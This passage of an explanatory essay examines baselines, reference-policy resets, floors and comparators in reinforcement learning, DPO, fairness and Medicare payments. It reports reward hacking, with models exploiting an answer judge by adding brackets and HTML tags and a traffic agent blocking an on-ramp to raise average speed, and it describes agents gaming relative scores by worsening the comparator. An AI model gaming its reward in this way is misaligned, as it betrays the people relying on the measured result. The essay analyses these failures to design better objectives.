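The sum runs over all possible answers. KL is zero when each answer's probability is the same under both models. If the reference splits its answers evenly between two options and the trained model splits them 90 to 10, KL is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37. The setting β determines how much each unit of KL lowers the objective. When β = 0, the objective no longer includes the starting model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this can lead to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities the model already had.

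The penalty matters most when the reward is easy to exploit. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small models on school mathematics problems, with another small model judging the answers. Without a penalty, one model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With a penalty based on a fixed reference, it rose to 55.5%. The researchers saw models exploit the judge by adding brackets and HTML tags. When a simple rule checked the answers instead, the penalty did not help, and the same model reached 72.4% with it and 72.9% without it.

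A fixed reference goes out of date because KL from it grows as the model moves away, whether the changes are good or bad. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the stale reference model problem. In a payment scheme, an old baseline can give the agent credit for gains it did not cause, whereas in training, an old reference penalizes the model for real improvements. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of training methods, training with automatically checked answers stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated penalty outweighs the reward. To address this, ProRL, a method for longer training runs, periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model.

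If each round of training reaches its best possible result, resetting the reference has the same effect as weakening the penalty. The policy that maximises J gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) e^(r/β).

After a reset, this policy becomes the new reference, and the next round multiplies it by e^(r/β) again. After i rounds, the probability is proportional to π_ref(y|x) e^(ir/β), the same result as a single round with a penalty of β/i. Ten rounds therefore reduce the effective penalty for moving away from the original reference to a tenth of its initial strength.

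In practice, resets can do better than a weaker penalty. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, with a separate reward model as the standard of truth, and to follow general instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge. The table shows how often the trained models' answers beat reference answers.

| Task | Model | Fixed reference | Periodic resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
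| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Instructions | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| Instructions | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| Instructions | Qwen 2.5 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% |

For summaries, the researchers also tried lowering β from the start and lowering it step by step to match the resets, but neither worked as well as resetting. They argue that a model that keeps training for some time after its reward levels off settles where small changes to it barely affect the reward, and that the reward model is more accurate there. A reset then lets training continue from that safer point. This fits their finding that longer gaps between resets worked better. But resets gave no clear benefit on general instructions.

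Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, applied the same idea to direct preference optimisation (DPO). Their method, TR-DPO, either copies the current model into the reference after a set number of steps or replaces the reference at every step with a weighted blend of the two. DPO can lower the probability of preferred and rejected answers together, pushing probability towards answers outside the training data. They suspected that resetting the reference would counter this, and in a toy problem TR-DPO did raise the probability of preferred answers and lower that of the outside ones.

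Periodic copying raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions, from 18.2% to 27.7%. A version of the model that had already learned to follow instructions gained less, rising from 40.3% to 42.8%, and did not improve on a second test. Ackermann and colleagues found almost no benefit from TR-DPO in their summary task, where it changed win rates by less than two points in either direction. GPT-4 judged most of the answers in the TR-DPO study, and Gorbatovski and colleagues themselves question whether such automatic judging is suitable.

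Updating the reference helped even less when the reward itself was badly wrong. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) used four simulated tasks: setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin, controlling traffic and watering tomatoes. In the traffic task, the faulty reward was average speed, and the agent raised it by blocking an on-ramp so that other cars could not join the highway. The paper introduces PBRR, a method that collects judgements about which of two courses of behaviour is better and uses them to correct the reward. It compares PBRR with methods that also learned from such judgements but held the agent close to a reference policy.

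Replacing the reference after each round with the policy from the previous round did not substantially improve those methods, and PBRR still did best. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had expected a fixed reference to limit the agent, because the reference policies in these tasks were poor. A likely reason is that a newer reference gives the agent more freedom but does not correct the reward that guides it. The experiment did not include a version of PBRR that updated its own reference.

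None of these training methods gives the model a reason to hold back as a Medicare group might. TR-DPO treats the current reference as a constant when it computes each change to the model, so it doesn't account for how that change will affect later references. The danger in updating the reference is instead that the model can drift far from where it started.

### How small steps add up

A limit on each step does not limit the whole journey to the same distance. Total variation distance makes this easy to calculate. For two policies p and q it is

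TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|,

which equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of answers. If π₀ is the original policy and πₙ the policy after n rounds, then

TV(π₀, πₙ) ≤ TV(π₀, π₁) + TV(π₁, π₂) + … + TV(πₙ₋₁, πₙ).

If each round can move the policy by at most 0.01, fifty rounds can move it by up to 0.5. A kind of answer that the original model gave 1% of the time could then make up 51% of the updated model's answers, although no round changed its share by more than one percentage point. The steps add up when a consistent flaw in the reward pushes the policy the same way every round, whereas steps in random directions would partly cancel out.

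The same happens with KL. Ackermann and colleagues use the inequality KL ≥ 2 × TV² for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an answer is harmful. A KL of 0.0002 per round permits a change of at most one percentage point. If 1% of answers are harmful at the start, a frozen reference with a total limit of 0.0002 lets that share rise only to about 1.2%. If the developer resets the reference after every round and applies the same limit each time, the share can reach about 32% after fifty rounds. Real training penalizes KL without setting a strict limit, so these figures show the most that such limits would allow, not what a typical run produces.

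Distance from the original model is not harmful in itself. Gorbatovski and colleagues scored models on provocative prompts for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Models trained with resets ended further from the original than those trained with a fixed reference, but scored higher at the same distance. A model can therefore move further without losing quality on those measures, though the test does not rule out harm on other prompts.

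### Choosing an updating rule

The Medicare evidence supports correcting the baseline every year for outside changes and keeping the agent's own results out of its next baseline as far as possible. Indexing for prices and patients' health corrects for outside changes without creating a ratchet effect. Using other providers' spending helps keep the agent's own results out, but the designer must then watch who joins and who leaves. If only the agent's own results are available, returning part of its past gains softens the penalty for good performance. Leaving some years out of the baseline can shift the penalty to the remaining years.

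The designer should also set the dates and formula for updating the baseline in advance. Under Medicare's extension option, groups already knew what they had spent in the first year when they decided whether to leave it out. A developer who can choose when to replace the old model in a comparison can similarly wait for a version that is easy to beat.

In model training, resetting the reference is worth trying when a fixed one has stalled progress and the reward is still reliable. The summary experiments suggest waiting until training has settled before each reset. The PBRR results suggest repairing a faulty reward before resetting.

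However often developers reset the reference, they can keep the original model and measure the total distance from it as well as the distance from the latest reference. Limiting the total would stop small steps from adding up unnoticed, but it would also bring back some of the stalling that resets are meant to relieve. Neither Ackermann and colleagues nor Gorbatovski and colleagues tested such a limit, so the case for it rests on the arithmetic of how small steps add up.

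## Adding an absolute floor

With a frozen baseline, the score changes only when the agent's own result changes. Many relative scores cannot use one because the comparator is a rival, another group of people or another answer from the same model. When both results move, the score does not show whether they rose or fell. If the agent's result V is 20 and the comparator's result C is 10, the difference stays at 10 whether both rise by 5 or both fall by 5, and the ratio stays at 2 whether both double or both halve.

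With an absolute floor v_min, the agent's task is to

maximise V − C subject to V ≥ v_min.

The floor limits how far V may fall in exchange for a larger lead.

### Ways to enforce the floor

Suppose the employer in the minutes-saved example sets a limit of 48 minutes for a typical task done with the assistant. The vendor can choose between three settings, each of which affects the aided times directly and the unaided times through lost practice.

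| Setting | Minutes with the assistant | Minutes without it | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Middle | 47 | 70 | 23 |
| Slow | 50 | 75 | 25 |

Without a floor, the slow setting scores best even though it is worst for the staff. A floor imposed as a hard constraint rules out that setting, so the vendor chooses the middle one.

A penalty instead subtracts κ points for each minute over the limit. The slow setting is two minutes over, so it scores 25 − 2κ and still beats the middle setting's 23 if κ is below 1. More generally, an agent below the floor loses 1 + κ points by lowering V one more unit, but it still gains if this also lowers C by more than 1 + κ. A penalty therefore may not stop an agent that can lower the comparator a lot by giving up a little V from breaking the floor.

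Under a strict priority order, the agent must first bring V up to the floor, or as near to it as possible, and only then increase its lead. If at least one option meets the floor, the agent makes the same choice as under a hard constraint. But if the limit were 35 minutes, a hard constraint would leave the vendor with no permitted setting, while a priority order would select the fast one. A hard constraint makes sense when the designer can decline to use the system, but a priority order is better for a service that has to keep running, such as a hospital.

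Developers often train models with penalties because training proceeds by small adjustments, and a penalty gives those adjustments a direction. They can also raise κ during training until V meets the floor, which makes the penalty act almost like a hard constraint.

### Floors that move with a baseline

A rule that a new system must do at least as well as the old one is an absolute floor only if the old system's result is a fixed number. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, studied a floor that is not fixed. They wanted to improve an existing policy using only a record of its past decisions, without trying anything out in the real environment. This matters in fields such as crop management, where a bad change may take years to show. Their aim was to

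maximise ρ(π, M̂) subject to ρ(π, M) ≥ ρ(π_b, M) − ζ for every M in Ξ.

Here ρ(π, M) is the expected return of policy π in environment M, π_b is the existing policy, and M̂ is the best estimate of the environment from the record. Ξ is the set of environments that are plausible given the record, and ζ is the shortfall the designer will tolerate.

If the dataset contains an action in a particular situation fewer than a set number of times, Laroche and colleagues' method makes the new policy take that action exactly as often as the old one did. The new policy can otherwise depart from the old one to improve performance. They proved that the resulting policy meets the floor with high probability, for a shortfall ζ that shrinks as the required number of examples grows. They then generated random datasets and trained policies on them 100,000 times. The method did better than earlier ones both on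 average and in the worst 1% of runs. A looser version, which could make rarely seen actions less frequent but not more frequent, has no proof of safety but was even safer in practice.

The floor in this method is whatever the old policy would achieve in the same environment. If conditions get worse, the floor falls too. This is fair to the agent, since a new treatment rule should not fail merely because patients are sicker. But it also permits any harm the old policy would have caused, and a poor old policy gives a low floor. Requiring 90% of a rival's result has the same weakness, because the requirement falls when the rival does worse. Requiring 90% of last year's recorded result sets an absolute floor, although if that record was inflated, the floor will be too.

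### How direct preference optimisation can lower both answers

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has two comparators, the frozen reference policy and the rejected answer, whose probability changes during training. The derivation of the loss shows how it loses information about the absolute probabilities of the two answers.

It starts from the policy that earns the most reward under a KL penalty:

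π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Calculating Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer. DPO avoids this with the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a judge prefers y⁺ to y⁻ is σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels, and the loss for one pair is

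L = −log σ(β [log π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)]).

Since π_ref is frozen, training can change this loss only through log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x). Halving both probabilities leaves the loss unchanged, because the subtraction that lets DPO run with little compute also removes the loss's dependence on the absolute probability of the preferred answer.

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can drive the loss towards its minimum just by making the rejected answer ever less likely. In one of its examples, the reference policy gives the preferred answer a probability of 40% and the rejected answer 10%. The table compares two possible results of training, with β = 0.1.

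| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | All other answers | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.693 |
| Model A | 20% | 0.1% | 79.9% | 0.517 |
| Model B | 80% | 5% | 15% | 0.626 |

For Model A, the preferred answer's log-ratio is log(0.2/0.4) = −0.69 and the rejected answer's is log(0.001/0.1) = −4.61. The gap is 3.91. Multiplying it by β gives 0.391, so the loss is log(1 + e^−0.391) = 0.517. Model B makes the preferred answer twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, which is what a developer would want. But its gap is only 1.39, so its loss is higher than Model A's.

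### A penalty for falling below the reference

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024), in *Smaug*, showed that the preferred answer does lose probability in practice and proposed a remedy, DPO-Positive. They had noticed that DPO did badly on pairs of answers that differ by only a few edits, and *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the remedy as a way to keep log-likelihoods high in such cases. It subtracts a term from the gap inside the brackets of the DPO loss:

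α · max(0, log [π_ref(y⁺|x) / π(y⁺|x)]).

The term is zero while the preferred answer is at least as likely as under the reference policy, and grows as its probability falls below that level. The weight α ranged from 5 to 500 in the original experiments, according to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024).

This is the penalty form of a floor, with V as the preferred answer's log-ratio, C as the rejected answer's log-ratio and v_min = 0. The model can therefore still profit by breaking the floor. If training divides the preferred answer's probability by f and the rejected answer's by g, the loss falls whenever

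g > f^(1+α).

With α = 5, halving the preferred answer's probability lowers the loss if the rejected answer becomes more than 64 times less likely. Model A made the rejected answer 100 times less likely, so its loss is 0.671, still lower than before training. With α = 50, the rejected answer would have to become about two quadrillion times less likely, and Model A's loss rises to 3.12.

An answer's probability can fall by a factor of 64 through small changes to the probabilities of its tokens, the words and word fragments from which a model builds text. The answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so in a 200-token answer, lowering each one by about 2% is enough.

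Pal and colleagues reported that DPO-Positive beat DPO on a wide range of datasets, including ones where the two answers differed a lot. They used DPO-Positive to train Smaug-72B, the first open model to average above 80% on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. That score also depends on the strength of the model they started from, so it is weak evidence of the penalty's own effect.

### When training to refuse reduced refusals

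*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) gave the problem its usual name, likelihood displacement. It occurs when the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls even though the loss also falls. The lost probability must go to other answers, and the harm depends on which ones.

To see where it goes, they trained three models on one prompt at a time, with single-token answers. Each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

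| Model | Training pair | Probability of the preferred word | Words that gained included |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 85% → 1% | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 65% → 44% | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 98% → 39% | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 99% → 3% | other spellings of "yes" |

The size of the fall is a poor guide to the damage. The largest fall, in the last row, is harmless because answering "yes" instead of "Yes" doesn't change the meaning. Gemma's fall was much smaller, but it moved probability towards the opposite answer.

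Razin and colleagues trace the effect to similarity between the two answers inside the model. DPO pushes the log-probability of one answer up and the other down, but the same network produces both, so pushing one down can drag the other with it. They measure similarity from the model's hidden embeddings, the lists of numbers with which it represents the text so far:

CHES = ⟨h⁺, h⁻⟩ − ‖h⁺‖²,

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the sums of these embeddings over the preferred and rejected answers. A higher CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity) means more similar answers. When the researchers trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, the groups with higher scores lost more probability, in exactly the predicted order. Edit distance, the cause that Pal and colleagues had suggested, did not predict the losses.

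They then tried to make two models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model marked which answers were refusals. Refusals were preferred to compliance, and a reward model chose the preferred answer when both were of the same type. Both models already refused often, so over 70% of the pairs were two refusals. After DPO, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Rates on unseen requests fell by similar amounts. The only purpose of the training was to increase refusals, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the fall.

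Adding supervised fine-tuning, which directly raises the probability of the preferred text, prevented the decline. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity raised refusals further. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusals fell again when more pairs were kept, so this remedy discards most of the data. Razin and colleagues do not claim that such failures always occur. Developers have used DPO successfully to improve general instruction following, where much of the displacement may be harmless.

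### Later tests and replacements

Cho and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters using DPO and confirmed that both the preferred and rejected answers became less likely. The preferred answers became more likely under DPO-Positive and under DPO with an added likelihood term, which works like the supervised fine-tuning in the refusal experiment. But with common settings, the likelihood term pushes the preferred answer's probability up at least ten times as strongly as DPO itself, and the model moved far from the reference policy. DPO-Positive kept the model close to the reference, but in a toy task with four prompts it mostly lowered the probability of the rejected answer, and on one prompt it hardly raised that of the preferred answer.

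Their own method, Bounded DPO, removes the reward for pushing the rejected answer ever lower. It replaces that answer's probability in the loss with a mixture:

π_mix(y⁻|x) = λ π(y⁻|x) + (1 − λ) π_ref(y⁻|x).

However unlikely the model makes the rejected answer, π_mix cannot fall below (1 − λ) π_ref(y⁻|x). This also creates a floor for the preferred answer. The model starts out identical to the reference policy, so the ratio π(y⁺|x)/π_mix(y⁻|x) starts at π_ref(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x). If every training step lowers the loss, the ratio never falls below that starting value, and therefore

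π(y⁺|x) ≥ (1 − λ) π_ref(y⁺|x).

With λ = 0.5, the preferred answer keeps at least half its original probability. In the numerical example, Model A's loss would be 0.694, slightly worse than before training, while Model B's would be 0.645. The proof covers a single-pair dataset and assumes that no step raises the loss, so it does not guarantee the floor in ordinary training.

Cho and colleagues compared the methods on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

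| Test | Model | DPO | DPO-Positive | DPO with likelihood term | Bounded DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 25.25 | 26.46 | 25.95 | 27.15 |
| IFEval | Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.73 | 72.46 | 73.53 | 74.28 |
| GSM8K | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 27.45 | 29.04 | 26.91 | 29.95 |

Bounded DPO came first each time, but the researchers ran each experiment only once and IFEval has 541 items, so differences of a point or so may be due to chance. DPO-Positive beat DPO on the small model but not on the larger one. These results support the penalty less strongly than Pal and colleagues' own results do.

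Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, changed which pairs receive a relative loss. In the widely used UltraFeedback dataset, about half the pairs have quality ratings less than one point apart. DPO worked worse on samples with smaller rating gaps. Their method, MixDPO, uses DPO on pairs rated at least half a point apart and supervised fine-tuning on the other 7,387. It did better than DPO and several variants on three tests with AI judges. Razin and colleagues discarded pairs whose embeddings were too similar, whereas Pang and colleagues kept pairs with similar ratings but stopped training the model to widen the gap between them. Pairs with similar ratings do not necessarily have similar embeddings, so the two studies may not be treating the same pairs as difficult.

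The abbreviation DPOP, which many papers use for DPO-Positive, now also refers to an unrelated method. Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, penalises the answer that the reference model would give, but only while the trained model assigns the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one. For a Llama 3 model, this raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 41.84% under DPO to 46.35%. However, a comparison between the two answers triggers the penalty, so the method sets no minimum probability for the preferred answer.

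### Levelling down

Fairness rules for machine learning can cause a similar decline. Many require a model's error rates to be nearly equal across groups, such as men and women. The gap between the groups is a relative score, so a developer can close it by making the model worse for the group it serves better. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down and argue that many current fairness methods reach equality this way, or even make every group worse off.

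Suppose a screening tool detects 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another. A developer can equalise the rates by lowering detection in the first group to 70%. Of every 100 patients with cancer in that group, 20 more would go undiagnosed, and nobody in the other group would benefit.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints instead. Such a constraint might require the tool to detect at least 80% of cancers in every group. Rates of 90% and 80% would pass, while 70% and 70% would fail. To comply, the developer has to improve the tool for the group it serves worse, perhaps by collecting more data on it.

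Some egalitarians would accept a degree of levelling down because they value equality in itself or think that unequal treatment marks people as inferior. Mittelstadt and colleagues examined these defences and concluded that fairness researchers do not do the measurement needed to justify levelling down in practice. A minimum rate leaves part of the gap between groups in place, which may be unacceptable where the law demands equal treatment. Designers can address this by first requiring the minimum for every group, then reducing the gap between groups while considering only models that meet it.

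The same problem arises in official statistics. In the UK, a child is in relative poverty if the household's income is below 60% of the current median. Relative child poverty fell in 2010–11, when median income also fell. If the median is £400 a week, the poverty line is £240, and a family on £235 is below it. If the median then drops to £385, the line drops to £231, and the family would no longer count as poor even if its income fell to £233.

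The Child Poverty Act 2010 also included a measure with a fixed line, 60% of the 2010–11 median income adjusted for prices. On that measure, a fall in other people's incomes cannot lift a family out of poverty. But like any frozen baseline, the line becomes outdated. After decades of growth, almost everyone may be above it, including families who can no longer afford what most people regard as normal. Together, the two measures show whether poor families are falling behind others and whether they are getting poorer.

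### Where to set the floor

The easiest floor to justify is the system's own past result, because it prevents backsliding and the designer already has the figure. DPO-Positive uses the reference policy as this kind of floor. But if the reference policy gave a good answer a probability of one in a million, the floor only keeps that answer from becoming rarer. A floor can instead come from a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, as in minimum rate constraints and some AI safety rules. Such a floor does not depend on past performance, but people have to agree on the number.

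The floor also needs a margin for measurement error. A tool whose true detection rate is exactly 80% will fall short of an 80% floor in nearly half of all tests. In a group with 100 cancer cases, the tool would need to detect about 87 for a regulator to be 95% confident that its true rate is above 80%. With 25 cases, it would need to detect about 23 or 24. A strict standard of proof is therefore hardest to meet for small groups, even when the tool works well for them.

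For an AI agent that acts widely in the world, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines the baseline value, V_∅, as the expected value of what would happen without the agent. This starts from the state of the world when the agent becomes available and includes whatever people would go on to achieve by themselves. An agent that does worse than V_∅ is harmful on balance. But a robot that breaks a vase and does nothing useful also falls below V_∅, so V_∅ alone cannot distinguish an accident from a disaster.

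They therefore add the orthogonal value, V_⊥, which is the expected value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. Formally, it is the value of the trajectory with the simplest probability distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe, among those independent of human preferences. An agent's performance V is η-catastrophic if

V ≤ η V_⊥ + (1 − η) V_∅,

where η runs from 0 to 1. At η = 0 the agent has done no better than its absence would have. At η = 1 it has undone everything that made the world better for people than an arbitrary arrangement of the same parts.

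Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with a 48-by-48 grid. People want to be near one square and far from another, and earlier human effort has already brought them close to the good one. A path chosen without knowing where these squares are is as likely to pass near the bad one as the good one, so V_⊥ is 0. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the favourable starting position and 3.7 from the progress people would make on their own. A designer willing to lose at most a tenth of the gap between V_⊥ and the baseline value would set the floor at about 7.0.

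An agent that kept the world exactly as it is today would score 4.1. Because of the split between 4.1 and 3.7, its η would be about 0.47, which by this definition is almost halfway to catastrophe, even though nothing had got worse. A floor at the present state of the world would let that agent pass, while a floor near V_∅ depends on a forecast of human progress.

The grid is too simple to show why a fall to V_⊥ would be catastrophic, so Marklund and colleagues use the computer game Minecraft, in which players build structures out of blocks. Randomizing the type of every block in a world with a city would destroy the city. They argue informally that any distribution simple enough to describe in a dozen programming symbols would have the same effect, because describing a good city takes far more. Such a world would be unlikely to contain anything the player especially hates, so V_⊥ is much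 better than the worst case. They regard the worst case as the wrong reference, since the usual worry about AI is that it will pursue the wrong goal, not that it will be malicious.

The definition is meant for theoretical work and would be hard to use for setting a real floor. Both values depend on people's true preferences, which designers cannot fully write down, and both are averages over everything the designer is uncertain about. In the grid example, an agent with a 95% chance of scoring 9 and a 5% chance of scoring −9 averages 8.1, which is above V_∅ even though −9 is close to the worst possible result. The original form of Laroche and colleagues' constraint is stricter in this respect, because the policy must meet the floor with a chosen probability across the plausible environments, not merely on average.

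### What a floor leaves open

An agent that has met the floor gains nothing from it by doing better. A government that wants fewer children below a fixed poverty line can make the quickest progress by helping families a few pounds short of it, while the poorest get nothing. One response is to reward the level itself as well as the comparison. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Essence of Beauty*, did this when training a model to rate photographs. They had tested an earlier model trained with a reward for ranking, which separated good photographs from bad ones but gave scores on the wrong scale. They therefore added a second reward that was highest when the model's score matched the average human rating. This method needs a known correct value for every training item, which most relative objectives lack.

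A floor also gives the agent a second target, which it can game like any other. A screening tool that flags every patient detects 100% of cancers in every group, so a minimum detection rate needs a matching limit on false alarms. Staff who must finish a task within 48 minutes can record one long task as two short ones.

Harms outside that measure also remain possible. In the DPO example, suppose a floor keeps the preferred answer at exactly 40% while the rejected answer falls from 10% to almost nothing. Nearly 10 percentage points then go to other answers, and the floor does not control which. In Cho and colleagues' toy task, DPO-Positive kept the preferred answers from losing probability, but answers outside the training data still gained some. A floor on one exact wording can also be too strict, because it forbids harmless shifts such as from "Yes" to "yes". For a developer who cares about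 refusals, a minimum refusal rate on a varied set of unsafe requests would be a better floor than a minimum probability for particular refusal texts. It would have caught the fall in the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, whatever wording the model used.

Above the floor, the agent still gains by making the comparator worse. If the floor rules out the slow setting, the vendor chooses the middle setting over the fast one, because it slows unaided staff by ten minutes and aided staff by only seven. Raising the floor to exclude the middle setting would work only until the vendor found another way to slow unaided staff more than aided staff.

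## Comparators the agent cannot affect: the conditions

Even with a floor in place, the vendor in the minutes-saved example gained by slowing unaided staff, because the employer timed them in the same office as the aided staff. Suppose the employer instead compares aided staff with staff in a similar office that has never had the assistant, where a typical task takes 60 minutes. The fast setting now saves 20 minutes, the middle one 13 and the slow one 10. The vendor chooses the fast setting, which is also best for the staff.

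Unlike a frozen baseline, this comparator can change. If a difficult month adds 8 minutes to every task in both offices, the savings stay the same. If it adds 8 minutes only in the other office, every saving rises by 8 minutes. The fast setting is best in both cases.

In general, let a be the agent's action and ω everything outside its control. If the comparator C depends on ω but not on a, the expected score is

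E[V(a, ω) − C(ω)] = E[V(a, ω)] − E[C(ω)].

The last term is the same for every action, so the action that maximises the expected score also maximises the expected result. V and C may still rise and fall together because of shared luck, since the proof requires only that the action does not affect C.

The result covers average differences, not every relative score. Suppose a rival always scores 10, and the agent can either score 9 for certain or take an even chance of scoring 0 or 12. The agent wins more often by gambling, although the gamble averages only 6. Ratios can also mislead, because V/C gives extra weight to situations where C is small. In both cases the agent may choose a worse action even though it has no effect on the comparator.

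### Payments based on other people's reports

The economists Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves used this result in the early 1970s to design payments that reward honesty. A group has to choose one of several options, and each person reports how much each option is worth to them. The designer picks the option x with the highest reported total and pays person i

Σ v̂_j(x) − h_i,

where the sum runs over everyone else's reported values v̂_j(x), and h_i depends only on other people's reports. If the payment is negative, the person pays.

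Person i therefore ends up with their own value for x, plus the others' reported value, minus h_i. Their report can't change h_i, so they do best if the designer picks the option with the highest sum of their own true value and the others' reported values. If they report honestly, the designer picks that option.

In Clarke's version, h_i is the highest total the others could have had without person i. Suppose Ann values a park at $70, while Bob and Cara value a car park on the same land at $40 and $20. The park wins, $70 to $60. Ann pays $60, which is what her presence costs the others, and Bob and Cara pay nothing. If Bob falsely claims $60, the car park wins, $80 to $70, but he then pays $50 for something worth $40 to him.

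The guarantee applies to one person at a time. If Bob and Cara both claim $100, the car park wins and neither pays anything, because either claim alone would have been enough for it to win. Two agents acting together may be able to affect a comparator that neither could affect alone.

### Baselines in policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods train a model by sampling answers and changing their probabilities according to the reward. After an answer y with reward r, the update is

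(r − b) ∇ log π(y|x).

Here ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction in which to move the model's parameters to make y more likely, and b is a baseline. *Dr. Kernel* (2026), which trains models to write code for graphics processors, includes a short proof that b does not alter the expected update if it does not depend on y:

E[b ∇ log π(y|x)] = b Σ π(y|x) ∇ log π(y|x) = b ∇ Σ π(y|x) = b ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities always sum to one, so adding the same amount to every reward has no effect on average.

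Suppose a model with one parameter gives answer A with probability 0.8 and answer B with probability 0.2. For a standard logistic model, ∇ log π is 0.2 for A and −0.8 for B. If the rewards are 10 and 9, the update is 2 after A and −7.2 after B, an average of 0.16. Subtracting a baseline of 9.5 from the rewards shrinks the updates to 0.1 and 0.4, but their average is still 0.16.

Two methods with the same average update can still get different results. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) studies a variant called natural policy gradient. Without a baseline, when all rewards are positive, every sampled action becomes more likely, so a run of bad draws can make the method repeat a poor action forever. Subtracting the policy's average reward as a baseline makes a below-average action less likely after it is drawn, and with suitable step sizes the method then reaches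 the best action with probability 1. The baseline helped by making the updates less aggressive, not by the usual explanation of reducing variance, which was unbounded with or without it.

### Difference rewards

When many agents contribute to one result G, paying each of them G makes it hard to learn which actions helped. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed difference rewards to solve this problem. Agent i receives

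D_i = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ, c_i),

where z is the list of everyone's actions, z₋ᵢ is the list without agent i's action, and c_i is a fixed default action. The subtracted term does not depend on what agent i does, so an action raises D_i only if it raises G. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* states the general rule, which is that a designer can subtract any function of the other agents' actions.

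*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, a survey by Wolpert and Tumer, tests difference rewards on agents that each choose a night to visit a bar. To illustrate, suppose that each of x visitors on a given night gets 12 − x units of enjoyment, so the night's total is x(12 − x). A seventh visitor would enjoy 5 units, but the total would fall from 36 to 35. If his default is to stay at home, his difference reward is 35 − 36 = −1. The totals for the other nights are the same in both cases and cancel, which removes the noise that their visitors would otherwise add to his reward.

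According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, any fixed default keeps the agent's interests aligned with the group's, but the choice of default affects how noisy the reward is. The paper also describes a version that compares the agent's action with its average action, which gives a clearer signal but is harder to compute.

The formula holds the other agents' actions fixed, so the comparator still depends on agent i's choice if that choice influenced them. For example, if the seventh visitor comes on Monday and two friends therefore stay away on Tuesday, removing only him from the record leaves the friends absent. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) deals with this by resetting everything the agent's action affects, which requires the designer to know what those effects are.

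### When the agent is part of its own comparator

Many comparators are averages that include the agent. If the agent makes up a share w of the average and the others average Z, then C = wV + (1 − w)Z and

V − C = (1 − w)(V − Z).

As long as the agent cannot affect Z and w is below 1, the best action stays the same. But each unit of improvement adds only 1 − w to the score, so the agent may improve less if improvement takes effort or resources.

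In Medicare's Shared Savings Program, a group of health care providers can affect the benchmark used to judge it. When CMS (2016), the agency that runs Medicare, added regional spending to later benchmarks, it counted a group's own patients in the regional average. Critics call this the "rural glitch" because one group can treat a large share of the patients in a rural county.

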